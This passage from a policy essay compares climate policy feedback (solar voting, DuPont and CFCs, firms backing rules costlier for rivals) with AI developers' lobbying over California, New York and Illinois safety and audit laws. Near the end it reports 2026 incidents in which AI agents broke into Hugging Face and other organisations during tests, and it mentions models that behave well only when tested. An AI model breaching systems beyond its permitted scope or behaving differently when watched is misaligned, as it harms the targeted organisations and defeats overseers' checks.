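The difference almost disappears in the second column. In Germany, where the estimate is most precise, the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.03 points. Umit also found no significant change in people's left-right position, trust in government or support for green parties.

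Comin and Rode (2023), in *Do Green Users Become Green Voters?*, reached the opposite conclusion about green parties. They compared 1,099 municipalities in the German state of Baden-Württemberg in elections from 1996 to 2021. Just as Stokes used wind speed to study turbines in Ontario, they used the shape of roofs, which affects the number of panels but not people's politics. Panels on an east-facing sloping roof produce about a quarter less electricity than panels on a south-facing one, and the direction a town's roofs face depends largely on the direction of its streets and rivers. Comin and Rode estimated how far solar power would have spread in each town given its roofs, then checked whether the Green vote grew faster where the roofs were better suited to solar.

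Comin and Rode estimated that each additional 1 percent of residential buildings with solar panels raised the Green share of the vote by 0.83 percentage points. The estimate was 0.47 points when they used only the direction of the roofs and ignored how sunny each place was.

These effects look too large to come from solar owners alone. If 100 of a town's 10,000 residential buildings get panels, their residents make up about 1 percent of the voters, or less if other people live in blocks of flats. More than four in five of these residents would have to switch to the Greens to raise the party's share by 0.83 points. At the lower end of the margin of error, about one in seven would have to switch, which is more plausible. The panels might also have influenced neighbours in the same town, or towns with roofs well suited to solar might have been moving towards the Greens for some other reason.

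Comin and Rode also analysed one of Umit's surveys, the German one, and found that homeowners with solar panels were more likely than other homeowners to move towards the Greens. They compared people with and without panels, after allowing for income, education, age and employment. Umit compared each person with their own earlier self, which also removes lasting differences between people that the survey did not record. Someone who has been growing more worried about the climate for years might both install panels and start to support the Greens. Comin and Rode checked whether people who had recently moved towards the Greens were more likely to install panels, and concluded that they were not. But their estimate for homeowners was positive and only narrowly missed statistical significance.

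Umit's design gives stronger evidence about individuals, though it may understate any effect. The German and British surveys count solar water heaters, which earn no feed-in tariff, along with panels that produce electricity. Umit also measured whether people identified with a green party, and people can vote for a party without identifying with it. Many probably did so in Baden-Württemberg, where a Green premier took office in 2011.

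Comin and Rode attribute the effect to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs don't fit their actions. Someone who has paid for solar panels can feel better about the purchase by deciding that the environment matters a great deal. The effect was no larger in years when feed-in tariffs were high, and they take this as evidence that owners weren't protecting their income. They found no gain for the Greens from large commercial solar systems, wind turbines or biogas plants, but that result is weak because their method does a poor job of predicting where companies build these.

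Such a change in attitude would be policy feedback that involves neither an organised lobby nor lower costs for the country as a whole. It could still lead to stricter policy. Greens in the German states helped raise the starting level of the national carbon price in 2019, and more Green votes would have strengthened their position. But neither study asked people about carbon prices.

### Comparisons that could separate the two effects

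To tell costs from lobbies, researchers need places where one changed without the other. World trade in solar panels has produced some.

| Type of place | Cost of solar power | Local industry | Expected if costs matter | Expected if lobbies matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports panels and makes none | Falls | Stays small | Stricter limits | Little change |
| Protects its panel factories with import duties | Stays higher | Grows | Little change | Stricter limits |
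| Loses its factories to imports | Falls | Shrinks | Stricter limits | Weaker limits, or none |

Germany lost most of its solar factories after 2011 but kept raising its renewable electricity targets, and in Spain solar power recovered after the solar lobby had lost. Both cases fit the cost effect better than the lobbying effect. However, Germany still had its wind industry and thousands of solar installers, and renewable energy targets are not limits on emissions. Installers are also a problem for the first row of the table, because any country that imports a lot of panels also employs people to fit them.

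Researchers could also compare legislators within a single electricity market. Cheap wind power lowers bills in every district, while a turbine factory employs people in only one or two. If legislators from the districts with factories were more willing to vote for a carbon price, lower bills could not explain the difference. Some Republicans did not defend the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits despite the investment in their districts, but this is only weak evidence against an interest-group effect because no carbon price was under consideration.

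Meckling and Trachtman (2023), in *The home state effect*, argue that American states' climate policies help shape which side firms take in national lobbying. Firms across the country can buy turbines and panels at similar prices, so cheaper technology alone would not explain why companies from some states are friendlier to climate policy than companies from others. This supports an interest-group effect, but one that works by changing the positions of existing firms. However, states with strict policies may have had friendlier companies from the start.

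The closest cross-country study, *Does Green Growth Foster Green Policies?*, covers renewable energy policy, but a test of sequencing would have to measure the effect on carbon prices. It would also need factories whose locations were unrelated to climate politics, much as Comin and Rode used roofs that happened to face south. For instance, a town with an old semiconductor plant might attract a solar cell maker whatever its residents thought about the climate.

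Even a good comparison could miss the effect of cheaper technology or stronger lobbies if each matters only when the other is present, as both comparisons did in the earlier worked example. If real politics works that way, a researcher who studied countries with cheap imported panels and no manufacturers would see no new carbon prices and might conclude that costs don't matter. A researcher who studied countries with large factories and expensive panels might likewise conclude that lobbies don't matter. Both would need to include countries with cheap panels and large manufacturers.

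## Companies that support rules costlier for their rivals

A company may support a regulation that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs even more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Because existing firms differ in how easily they can comply, a regulation can win business support this way even without a subsidised industry. Chemical and energy companies have backed rules partly for this reason, and critics accuse some AI developers of doing the same.

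### How a costly rule can pay

Suppose a rule costs firm A $2 million a year and firm B $10 million. B has to raise its prices, and the customers who leave B are worth $5 million to A. A ends up $3 million ahead and supports the rule. If most of those customers went to a foreign producer instead and A gained only $1 million, the rule would leave A $1 million worse off.

Salop and Scheffman (1983) developed the idea for antitrust law in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A firm that tries to ruin a competitor by cutting prices loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor stays in business. In their model, a dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost. The price rises most when buyers can't easily do without the product.

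Regulation is one of several methods they list for raising rivals' costs. A mandatory product standard, for example, may shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing. They treat such tactics as generally bad for consumers, who pay higher prices. But an emissions limit also prevents damage that their analysis leaves out, so the public can gain from a rule a company supports for selfish reasons.

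### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for more than a decade, then came out in favour of international limits in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) trace how the company changed its position.

CFCs had become a poor business by then. American consumers and regulators had turned against their use in spray cans in the 1970s, which left factories with too much capacity and kept prices flat in real terms for more than ten years. European governments rejected a similar ban, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market. DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new estimates put the likely ozone loss at 2 to 4 percent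 and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further regulation.

British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists began a review that found that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario. That September, DuPont announced that it supported limits on world production.

Limits on CFCs would make substitutes worth developing. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. Most customers could bear the increase. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3 percent, to the refrigerator's cost.

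DuPont maintained that it had simply followed the science. The timing partly supports this, since the company changed its position after its own review. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay with the substitutes, which left less to discuss in 1988.

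DuPont may also have supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected regulation anyway. In 1986 the environmental manager of its CFC division believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Rules that applied only in the United States could have let European producers gain market share, as they had in the 1970s. The treaty bound those producers too, and its 50 percent cut was milder than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposal for a complete phase-out within a decade.

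European producers suspected a commercial motive, fearing that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. DuPont had patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. However, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) found little sign of a hidden breakthrough. The study counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 CFC substitutes. Both counts were low and flat until 1987, then rose steadily. Patents on the substitutes increased by about 400 percent relative to patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, or by 135 percent under a more cautious method.

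Dugoua found no spike in patents once the treaty guaranteed a market, when a company with a finished product would have rushed to patent it. The figures cover all inventors, so they don't show exactly what DuPont knew, but they suggest that in 1986 it had a head start in research and still had years of work to do.

All three explanations are probably partly true. The science made regulation likely, regulation would create a market for expensive substitutes, and DuPont was well placed to supply it. Expected regulation is the most likely deciding factor, because DuPont had known about the substitutes for years without asking for limits on CFCs.

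DuPont is only a partial example of raising rivals' costs. It expected to gain most by replacing its own cheap product with a more profitable substitute, which it could do only if nobody else could sell the cheap one either. The large European producers stood to gain in the same way. The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not make the substitutes.

DuPont was also less enthusiastic about rules that threatened its new products. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, substitutes that still did some damage to the ozone layer, DuPont urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Twenty years after the Montreal Protocol, it backed a phase-out of HFCs, which were later substitutes. A DuPont manager explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in this industry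 make money at the beginning and the end of a product's life. Chemours, which took over DuPont's coolant business in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the next generation of coolants. According to The Intercept (2018), it sought the EPA's help to promote these coolants and hold off greener alternatives.

### Cleaner firms and dirtier competitors

Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, applies the same reasoning to carbon emissions. The model has two firms, *i* and *j*, that sell the same product. A rule of strictness *r* adds *r*/*F* to the cost of each unit a firm makes. *F* is the firm's "green capital", meaning anything that makes compliance cheaper, such as newer machinery or a supply of hydropower. Firm *i*'s profit is

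*π*<sub>i</sub> = [*α* + *r*(1/*F*<sub>j</sub> − 2/*F*<sub>i</sub>)]² / 9

where *α* reflects the size of the market. Profit rises with strictness only if *F*<sub>i</sub> is more than twice *F*<sub>j</sub>, so complying must cost the competitor more than twice as much. The table shows what happens when *α* is 30.

| Situation | Cost per unit to A | Cost per unit to B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
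| No rule | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B is far dirtier | 1 | 5 | 121 | 49 |
| B is twice as dirty | 1 | 2 | 100 | 81 |
| B is slightly dirtier | 1 | 1.5 | 97 | 87 |

A small advantage is therefore not enough. In the last row, A would be hurt less than B but would still prefer no rule.

Subsidies for lagging firms, including free emission allowances, could undermine the business support they were meant to build. Suppose, in the model, that the government subsidises new equipment for B, cutting its cost of complying from 5 to 2. B then has less reason to fight the rule, but A loses its reason to support it. Kennard shows that the loss of A's support can matter more, leaving the country with weaker regulation than if B had stayed dirty.

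If A and B also compete with one foreign firm that the rule doesn't cover, the threshold rises further, and A will lobby for the rule only if it has at least three times B's green capital.

The American aluminium industry split roughly this way over the national carbon price bill that passed the House in 2009. Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydropower that supplied nearly 70 percent of its smelting, was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Its competitor Noranda ran a single smelter in Missouri on power almost entirely from coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

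Kennard tested the idea on publicly traded American companies, counting a company as a supporter if it both reported lobbying on climate and publicly backed the bill. Companies were more likely to support it when more of their competitors were in areas that relied on coal. An increase of one standard deviation in competitors' exposure to coal raised the likelihood of support by about 70 percent, for example from 10 in 1,000 companies to 17. A company's own exposure to coal made no significant difference.

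This result fits the theory's prediction, but it is a correlation. It also relies on companies' locations as a rough proxy for what a carbon price would cost them.

Xcel Energy, which supported Colorado's 2019 emissions law, had opposed the state's renewable quota in 2004. It then found that the quota placed a heavier burden on competitors with old gas plants. Xcel gained market share and backed a stricter quota in 2007. It was an established company that had learned from an earlier policy that it could profit from regulation, so its support did not depend on the growth of a new industry.

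Total lobbying spending is a poor measure of opposition to climate regulation if some of the money comes from companies that support rules costlier for their rivals. American firms spent over a billion dollars on climate lobbying between 2006 and 2009. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) proposes a U-shaped relationship between emissions and lobbying spending, in which the highest and lowest emitters spend the most.

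### Support and acceptance

Many companies with high emissions have no advantage over their competitors but could pay to become clean. In *The Decarbonization Bargain*, Kupzok and Nahm call the industries these companies belong to "decarbonizable". They include carmaking, steel, chemicals and power. Kupzok and Nahm studied more than 200 documents and interviewed 17 industry representatives in Germany, the United States and Britain. They argue that such companies have become willing to accept climate targets in return for public money for new equipment.

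These companies do not necessarily support carbon pricing. Kupzok and Nahm expect them to keep opposing policies meant only to penalise pollution. A steelmaker that accepts a subsidy for a hydrogen furnace may stop fighting a net-zero target and still lobby for free emission allowances, as European industry does. The subsidy weakens opposition to climate policy in general but does not win new supporters for carbon pricing.

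Companies may also support a rule because they think they can't stop it. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, distinguish "sincere" support, which matches a company's economic interests, from "strategic" support, which a company offers to avoid something worse. Political pressure tends to produce strategic support. A change in the company's costs or markets can make the support sincere, and an earlier policy may have caused that change.

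A company's support for a rule is strategic when the company backs it only because it expects regulation anyway. Such support can disappear when the pressure for regulation does, whereas a company that expects to profit from a rule will defend it even under a hostile government. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs in 1986 looks at least partly strategic. By 1991, when it had committed itself to producing the substitutes, it was urging the EPA to phase out CFCs faster.

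Strategic support can still help pass a law. Trachtman and colleagues found that climate bills in American states benefited even when utilities only became neutral. In Democratic-leaning states, utilities that oppose climate policy also risk damaging their relations with the politicians who regulate them. Chevron may have stayed neutral on Proposition 23 for a similar reason.

### How AI developers have lobbied

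Since 2024, the large American AI developers have had to take positions on a series of state safety bills. The first, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to change it, including by removing a new state agency and the power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

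California passed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final votes. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a European code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it a positive step. Google left most of the public argument to trade associations, several of which opposed the bill.

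New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried that it was too broad and might harm smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

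The companies also disagreed about whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for pre-emption. Congress then considered a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

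Campaign spending has followed a similar pattern. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes strict state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

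In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, going further than its March 2025 proposal, which relied on voluntary cooperation with the government. But a national law could also replace the state laws that OpenAI has long wanted to escape, so it is unclear from the call alone how strict a law OpenAI would accept.

OpenAI's record fits strategic support fairly well. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licences for the most powerful models in 2023, when Congress seemed ready to regulate. Two years later, under a government hostile to regulation, he told senators that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic fits less well, because it opposed the ban on state laws when the political climate favoured the ban. Vormedal and Meckling would expect even a sincere supporter to keep quiet then. Anthropic may believe in the rules, or it may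 benefit from a reputation for safety among customers and the researchers it wants to hire.

### Does a safety advantage predict support?

If AI developers behaved like the firms in Kennard's model, those with the largest lead in safety would support regulation most. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, published safety grades in December 2024 that allow a rough test. It gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and Meta an F. The order matches the companies' positions on regulation reasonably well, since Anthropic was the most supportive and Meta was among the most opposed.

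But four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the grades took lobbying on safety rules into account, so part of the match is automatic. Elon Musk is also a counterexample, because he publicly supported SB 1047 though his company, xAI, received a D−.

A company can also have a high grade without having a cost advantage over its rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, so the law added little to their costs. Under the model, none of them will gain market share from the law if compliance costs each about the same. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that it was trying to burden its competitors.

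SB 1047 divided the companies more. Meta released its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone could run and modify a copy. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor use and withdraw a dangerous model, but Meta could not recall copies. Legislators limited the bill's shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control, but Meta still objected that liability for what others did with its models would discourage open release. Anthropic had an advantage here because it does not release the weights of its main models.

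### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a rule or agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and of harming start-ups. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge, saying the aim was to regulate open models out of existence.

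Amodei replied that Anthropic sells its models to many start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. Altman had said in 2023 that licensing should not burden small companies or open-source projects.

The text of SB 53 largely supports Amodei. The law covers only developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would take about 69 million hours to do that, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour. The main duties, including the published safety plan, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The final version of the RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, but it generally covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

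The burden also falls unevenly on the companies that are covered. If complying costs $5 million a year, a developer whose annual revenue has just passed $500 million spends 1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion spends 0.05 percent. A fast-growing challenger therefore pays proportionately more than its larger rivals, although 1 percent is unlikely to stop it from catching up.

Small companies could also suffer from a law that exempts them. If liability led Meta to stop releasing its free models, a start-up that builds its product on them would have to find a replacement and might end up paying OpenAI or Anthropic. This objection is somewhat persuasive against SB 1047, but much less so against SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

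## Whether AI safety progress could create support for AI regulation

Better AI safety methods could help AI regulation in the same two ways that solar subsidies were supposed to help carbon pricing, by making compliance cheaper and by creating companies that earn money from the rules. Many of those companies would sell AI assurance, which is the testing, auditing and certification of AI systems by parties other than their developer. In 2026 the legislatures of California and Illinois passed bills that give auditors a role in AI regulation, but audit firms played little visible part in winning them.

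### From solar panels to safety methods

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year running its models, and lawmakers want every answer to pass through a filter that blocks instructions for biological weapons. If the filter adds 20 percent to running costs, the rule costs the developer $200 million a year. If researchers find a filter that adds only 1 percent, the rule costs $10 million a year, and this cost effect gives the developer much less reason to fight the rule.

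Some safety problems have no known solution, however much a developer spends. Nobody can yet prove that an advanced model will never deceive the people who run it, so a rule that required such proof would amount to a ban. If someone found a method that worked, developers could comply by paying to use it, much as CFC producers could comply with restrictions by paying to switch to substitutes.

Better tests would also help lawmakers write rules. Regulators can calculate a coal plant's emissions from the fuel it burns, but they have no equally reliable measure of how dangerous a model is. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce complained that an early version of SB 813 used phrases such as "acceptable mitigation of risk" without objective criteria, according to a committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A good test would provide such criteria. In Pahle and colleagues' terms, it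 would lower an institutional barrier as well as the cost.

The interest-group effect would come from companies that profit from regulation. Laws that require audits or monitoring would benefit auditors and makers of monitoring software. Insurers might sell more policies if developers were liable for harm, but they might also lobby to limit their payouts.

The comparison with climate policy is an inference from how the two kinds of policy work, and people in the Californian debate mostly made other comparisons. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, likened AI audits to financial ones, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic likened advanced models to aeroplanes. But TechEquity Action, a campaign group that supported AB 1405, did make the first step of the argument. It predicted that the bill would "create a new professional sector of AI auditors", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's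 *AB 1405*. The claim that those auditors would then lobby for stricter rules rests only on the climate cases, because the profession is too new to have a record.

### Who asked for audits?

At least four Californian bills, including SB 53, had an audit requirement in an early version but later lost it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee quotes a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". This is a circular problem, because lawmakers hesitate to require audits while there are few auditors, and few people become auditors while no law requires audits.

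California's AB 1405 and SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, are meant to establish AI auditors before any requirement to hire them. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from auditing whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess the risks of AI models. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

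The table shows who had registered support with the legislature at different stages. It draws on the committee analyses above, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| Bill and date | Auditors and would-be auditors | AI developers | Other supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, April 2025 | Fathom | None | 21 individuals |
| AB 1405, July 2025 | None | None | 3 campaign groups |
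| SB 813, July 2026 | Fathom, Eticas | None | 8 organisations, 4 academics |
| AB 1405, August 2026 | Fathom, A-LIGN | Anthropic | 6 organisations |
| SB 813, August 2026 | Fathom | Anthropic | Encode, a campaign group |

Only two of these names are established audit businesses: Eticas, which audits algorithms, and A-LIGN, which sells security and compliance audits. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, is harder to classify because it may want a role in regulation but has no shareholders who would profit from fees. In 2025 the Senate committee called it "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", the bill's name at the time for a private certifier. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify and that it was one of them. But it is a non-profit, and it states in its *Open Letter* that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations.

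OpenAI announced its support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Support that late requires little of a company, and it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's interests than an endorsement before the votes would have been. Anthropic had supported both bills in August, arguing that SB 813 would help create "an ecosystem of independent evaluators". The request for regulation therefore came from a regulated company rather than from the evaluators who would form a constituency for it.

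Accountants may gain more from AB 1405 than any of its named supporters. Under the bill, licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting requirements, and the state accountancy board coordinates enforcement for them. No accountancy body appears on the lists of supporters, but the profession is large and well organised. If AI audits grow into a big business, much of it could go to firms that already audit company accounts, just as some utilities profited from wind power.

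### A small market

The first version of SB 813 would have given certifiers far more business than the final law. Once a private certifier had approved a model, its developer would have had a defence against most lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Suppose a developer expects such lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year, and certification or an audit costs $2 million. If certification cut the expected cost of lawsuits by 90 percent, it would be worth $18 million, and the developer would buy it. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. If an audit cut the expected cost by 5 percent, it would be worth $1 million, and the developer wouldn't buy it.

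The liability shield was the closest thing in either bill to a feed-in tariff, because it would have given certifiers a steady supply of customers. It would also have made injured people bear the cost, so consumer lawyers and several campaign groups fought it. Legislators weakened and then dropped the shield, which left the new certifiers with much less to sell.

The Illinois legislature went further in May 2026 by passing SB 315, which would make audits compulsory for large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, they would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, and publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it.

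Even compulsory audits may not create much of a lobby. If ten developers each pay $2 million a year, auditors earn $20 million in total, enough to employ about 80 people at $250,000 each. Anthropic gave $20 million to a single political group in February 2026, and Leading the Future, which is backed by the developers' allies, started with $100 million. A bipartisan draft federal bill would require audits twice a year, which would double the audit market to a still small $40 million.

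Mandatory audits of ordinary AI products could create a larger constituency for regulation. The day after Newsom signed the two audit laws, he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). But the firms that do these audits may not know how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. They would have a reason to defend chatbot audits, but not necessarily to support limits on the most advanced models.

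AI assurance already existed before these mandates. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the UK sold it and employed about 12,600 people, although only 84 specialised in it. But in California the audit firms arrived late and in small numbers, and most of the industry that advocates hope for would result from the laws. This sequence is less like the German feed-in tariff than Kelsey's ozone case, in which a mild rule came first and firms invested in response.

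### Auditors need developers

Solar power replaces coal power, so a solar company can gain when a coal plant closes. Safety methods, by contrast, are mostly part of the product that regulators want to control, and the largest developers build many of them in-house. An auditor loses a client when a developer stops training a dangerous model.

Auditors would earn money every year from annual audits but nothing from a ban, so they are likely to support rules that require more checking and to be much less enthusiastic about rules that stop development. This would be a serious weakness if the most important regulation turned out to be a limit on what developers may build.

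Auditors also depend on developers for their income. SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an auditor with five equal clients still risks losing a fifth of its revenue if it fails one of them and that client goes elsewhere. The Senate committee warned in 2025 that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. BSA, a software industry association that opposed the bill, argued that a state designation could itself make an assessor look credible. BSA's members have an interest in avoiding audits, but a weak auditor with an official title could be worse than having no auditor.

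Other sources of funding would reduce this dependence. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator relies on a single developer. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, already runs on donations. Donations protect its independence, but donors could stop giving as easily as a government could cut a subsidy.

Like solar installers, AI auditors would have little capital at risk. Their main assets are skilled people and tests, and the people can work for an AI developer if the rules disappear.

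Safety research can even strengthen the companies that regulators want to restrain, whereas research on solar cells gave coal companies no comparable help. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop, made chatbots follow instructions well enough for companies to sell them.

### Sharing a method removes the advantage

Published safety research lowers costs for every developer. This is good for safety and should reduce opposition to regulation, but it also removes the cost advantage that would give one company a reason to support regulation.

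Kennard's model can show both effects. In the earlier example, a rule that cost firm B five times as much as firm A raised A's profit from 100 to 121 and cut B's from 100 to 49. Suppose A's costs are lower because it has a better safety method. If A publishes the method and B adopts it, the rule adds only 1 to each firm's cost per unit, and each earns about 93. B's loss from the rule shrinks from 51 to 7, so B has little reason to fight it. But A now loses 7 as well and would prefer no rule.

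The two effects therefore work against each other, as they did when solar manufacturing moved to China. The conflict is stronger for AI because a published method can spread immediately and a developer can use it without building a factory. A company could keep its political advantage by hiding its safety methods, but its rivals' models would then remain more dangerous.

Fathom argued that developers who earn verification would gain a market advantage, and called this "a race to the top". If hospitals and banks will pay more for a verified model, a company can profit from good safety even when its methods are public. But if customers will pay enough for safety without a law, developers will buy audits voluntarily, and auditors will have less need for one.

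### When safety becomes a reason not to regulate

Developers that have made their models safer can argue that the government does not need to interfere. BSA made a similar argument about SB 813, saying that existing tools such as impact assessments and risk management programmes could keep AI responsible without outside audits. In late September 2026, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

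The argument is weakest when a safety measure is cheap but not every developer uses it. Suppose nine of ten developers use a filter that accounts for 1 percent of their running costs, while the tenth leaves it out to save money. The nine have shown that a rule requiring the filter would be affordable, and the rule is needed because the tenth has not adopted it voluntarily. But voluntary action can look adequate until the tenth developer's model causes harm, so lawmakers may not act before then.

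Cheap solar power created a milder version of this problem. It gave Republicans a reason to stop subsidising wind and solar in 2025, but it did not make coal plants clean. A safety method can make the regulated product itself less harmful, so its success removes some of the case for regulation along with the resistance to it. That is good if the method works and everyone uses it, but bad if the method just hides the problem, for instance by teaching a model to behave well only during tests.

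The opponents whom lower costs might win over also differ between climate and AI regulation. A carbon price raises household bills, so cheaper clean technology can reduce opposition from voters as well as industry. Few voters would notice the cost of an AI audit. Resistance to AI regulation comes mainly from developers, associations worried about conflicting state laws, and politicians who fear losing ground to other countries. Cheaper compliance helps win over developers and, to some extent, those politicians, but it does little about conflicting state laws.

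### How long would it take?

The climate coalitions in Germany and California had between seven and more than thirty years to grow before their main tests. If a coalition for AI regulation started growing with the first compulsory audits in Illinois, it would not have had even seven years until 2035.

An AI audit industry might grow faster than a wind industry, since it needs no factories and accountants could move into it quickly. It could also become outdated faster. The models that auditors will examine in Illinois in 2028 don't exist yet, and tests designed for current models may not work on them. Auditors who have invested in one kind of test might keep defending it because it is profitable, even after it stops detecting the problems that matter. This would be an example of what Pahle and colleagues call "bad lock-in."

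### The incidents of 2026

AI security incidents may have influenced lawmakers more than any constituency did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. California had enacted two new audit laws two months later.

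This explanation fits the timing of most of the legislation poorly. Illinois passed its audit requirement in May. The California Assembly had approved AB 1405 by 62 to 4 in June 2025, and the Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31 to 7 before the July attack. Newsom's own panel on AI had recommended independent evaluation in 2025, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813.

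AB 1405 is the most ambiguous case. The bill had been waiting in the Senate since the summer of 2025, and the appropriations committee released it on 13 August 2026, a month after the attack. But Bauer-Kahan and McNerney had already announced that they would revise their bills to work together. SB 813 became less ambitious after the incidents. The July version would have created a state commission to write AI safety standards, while the final law has an agency designate assessors and convene working groups.

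The stated reasons for the bills don't show whether the incidents prompted them. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Bauer-Kahan arguing that industry can't "grade its own homework" and McNerney warning that AI poses significant risks without guardrails. Neither quotation mentions an incident, although both would make sense as a response to one. The incidents could also have made it easier for Newsom, who vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024, to sign these bills.

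On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that moved some deadlines in both laws forward by about a year. It also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies, a government-verified "kill switch" and reports of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The audit industry's interests don't explain these requests, but a month of news about escaped agents does.

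The incident explanation and the constituency explanation are both weak, the latter because there was hardly a constituency. Years of work by campaign groups, and the willingness of two large developers to accept outside checks, explain more of the legislation than either explanation does. Anthropic's shift towards binding rules also came before the July attack. Amodei wrote in June that once abstract risks were "clearly here". Earlier evidence of what models could do may well have influenced both him and lawmakers.

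An incident and an organised group can also combine to produce a law. Chernobyl turned Germans against nuclear power, and owners of small hydropower plants helped turn that opposition into a feed-in law. In California, the two bills were well advanced when the incidents happened, so the governor could sign and then accelerate them.

### Should political benefits decide what to fund?

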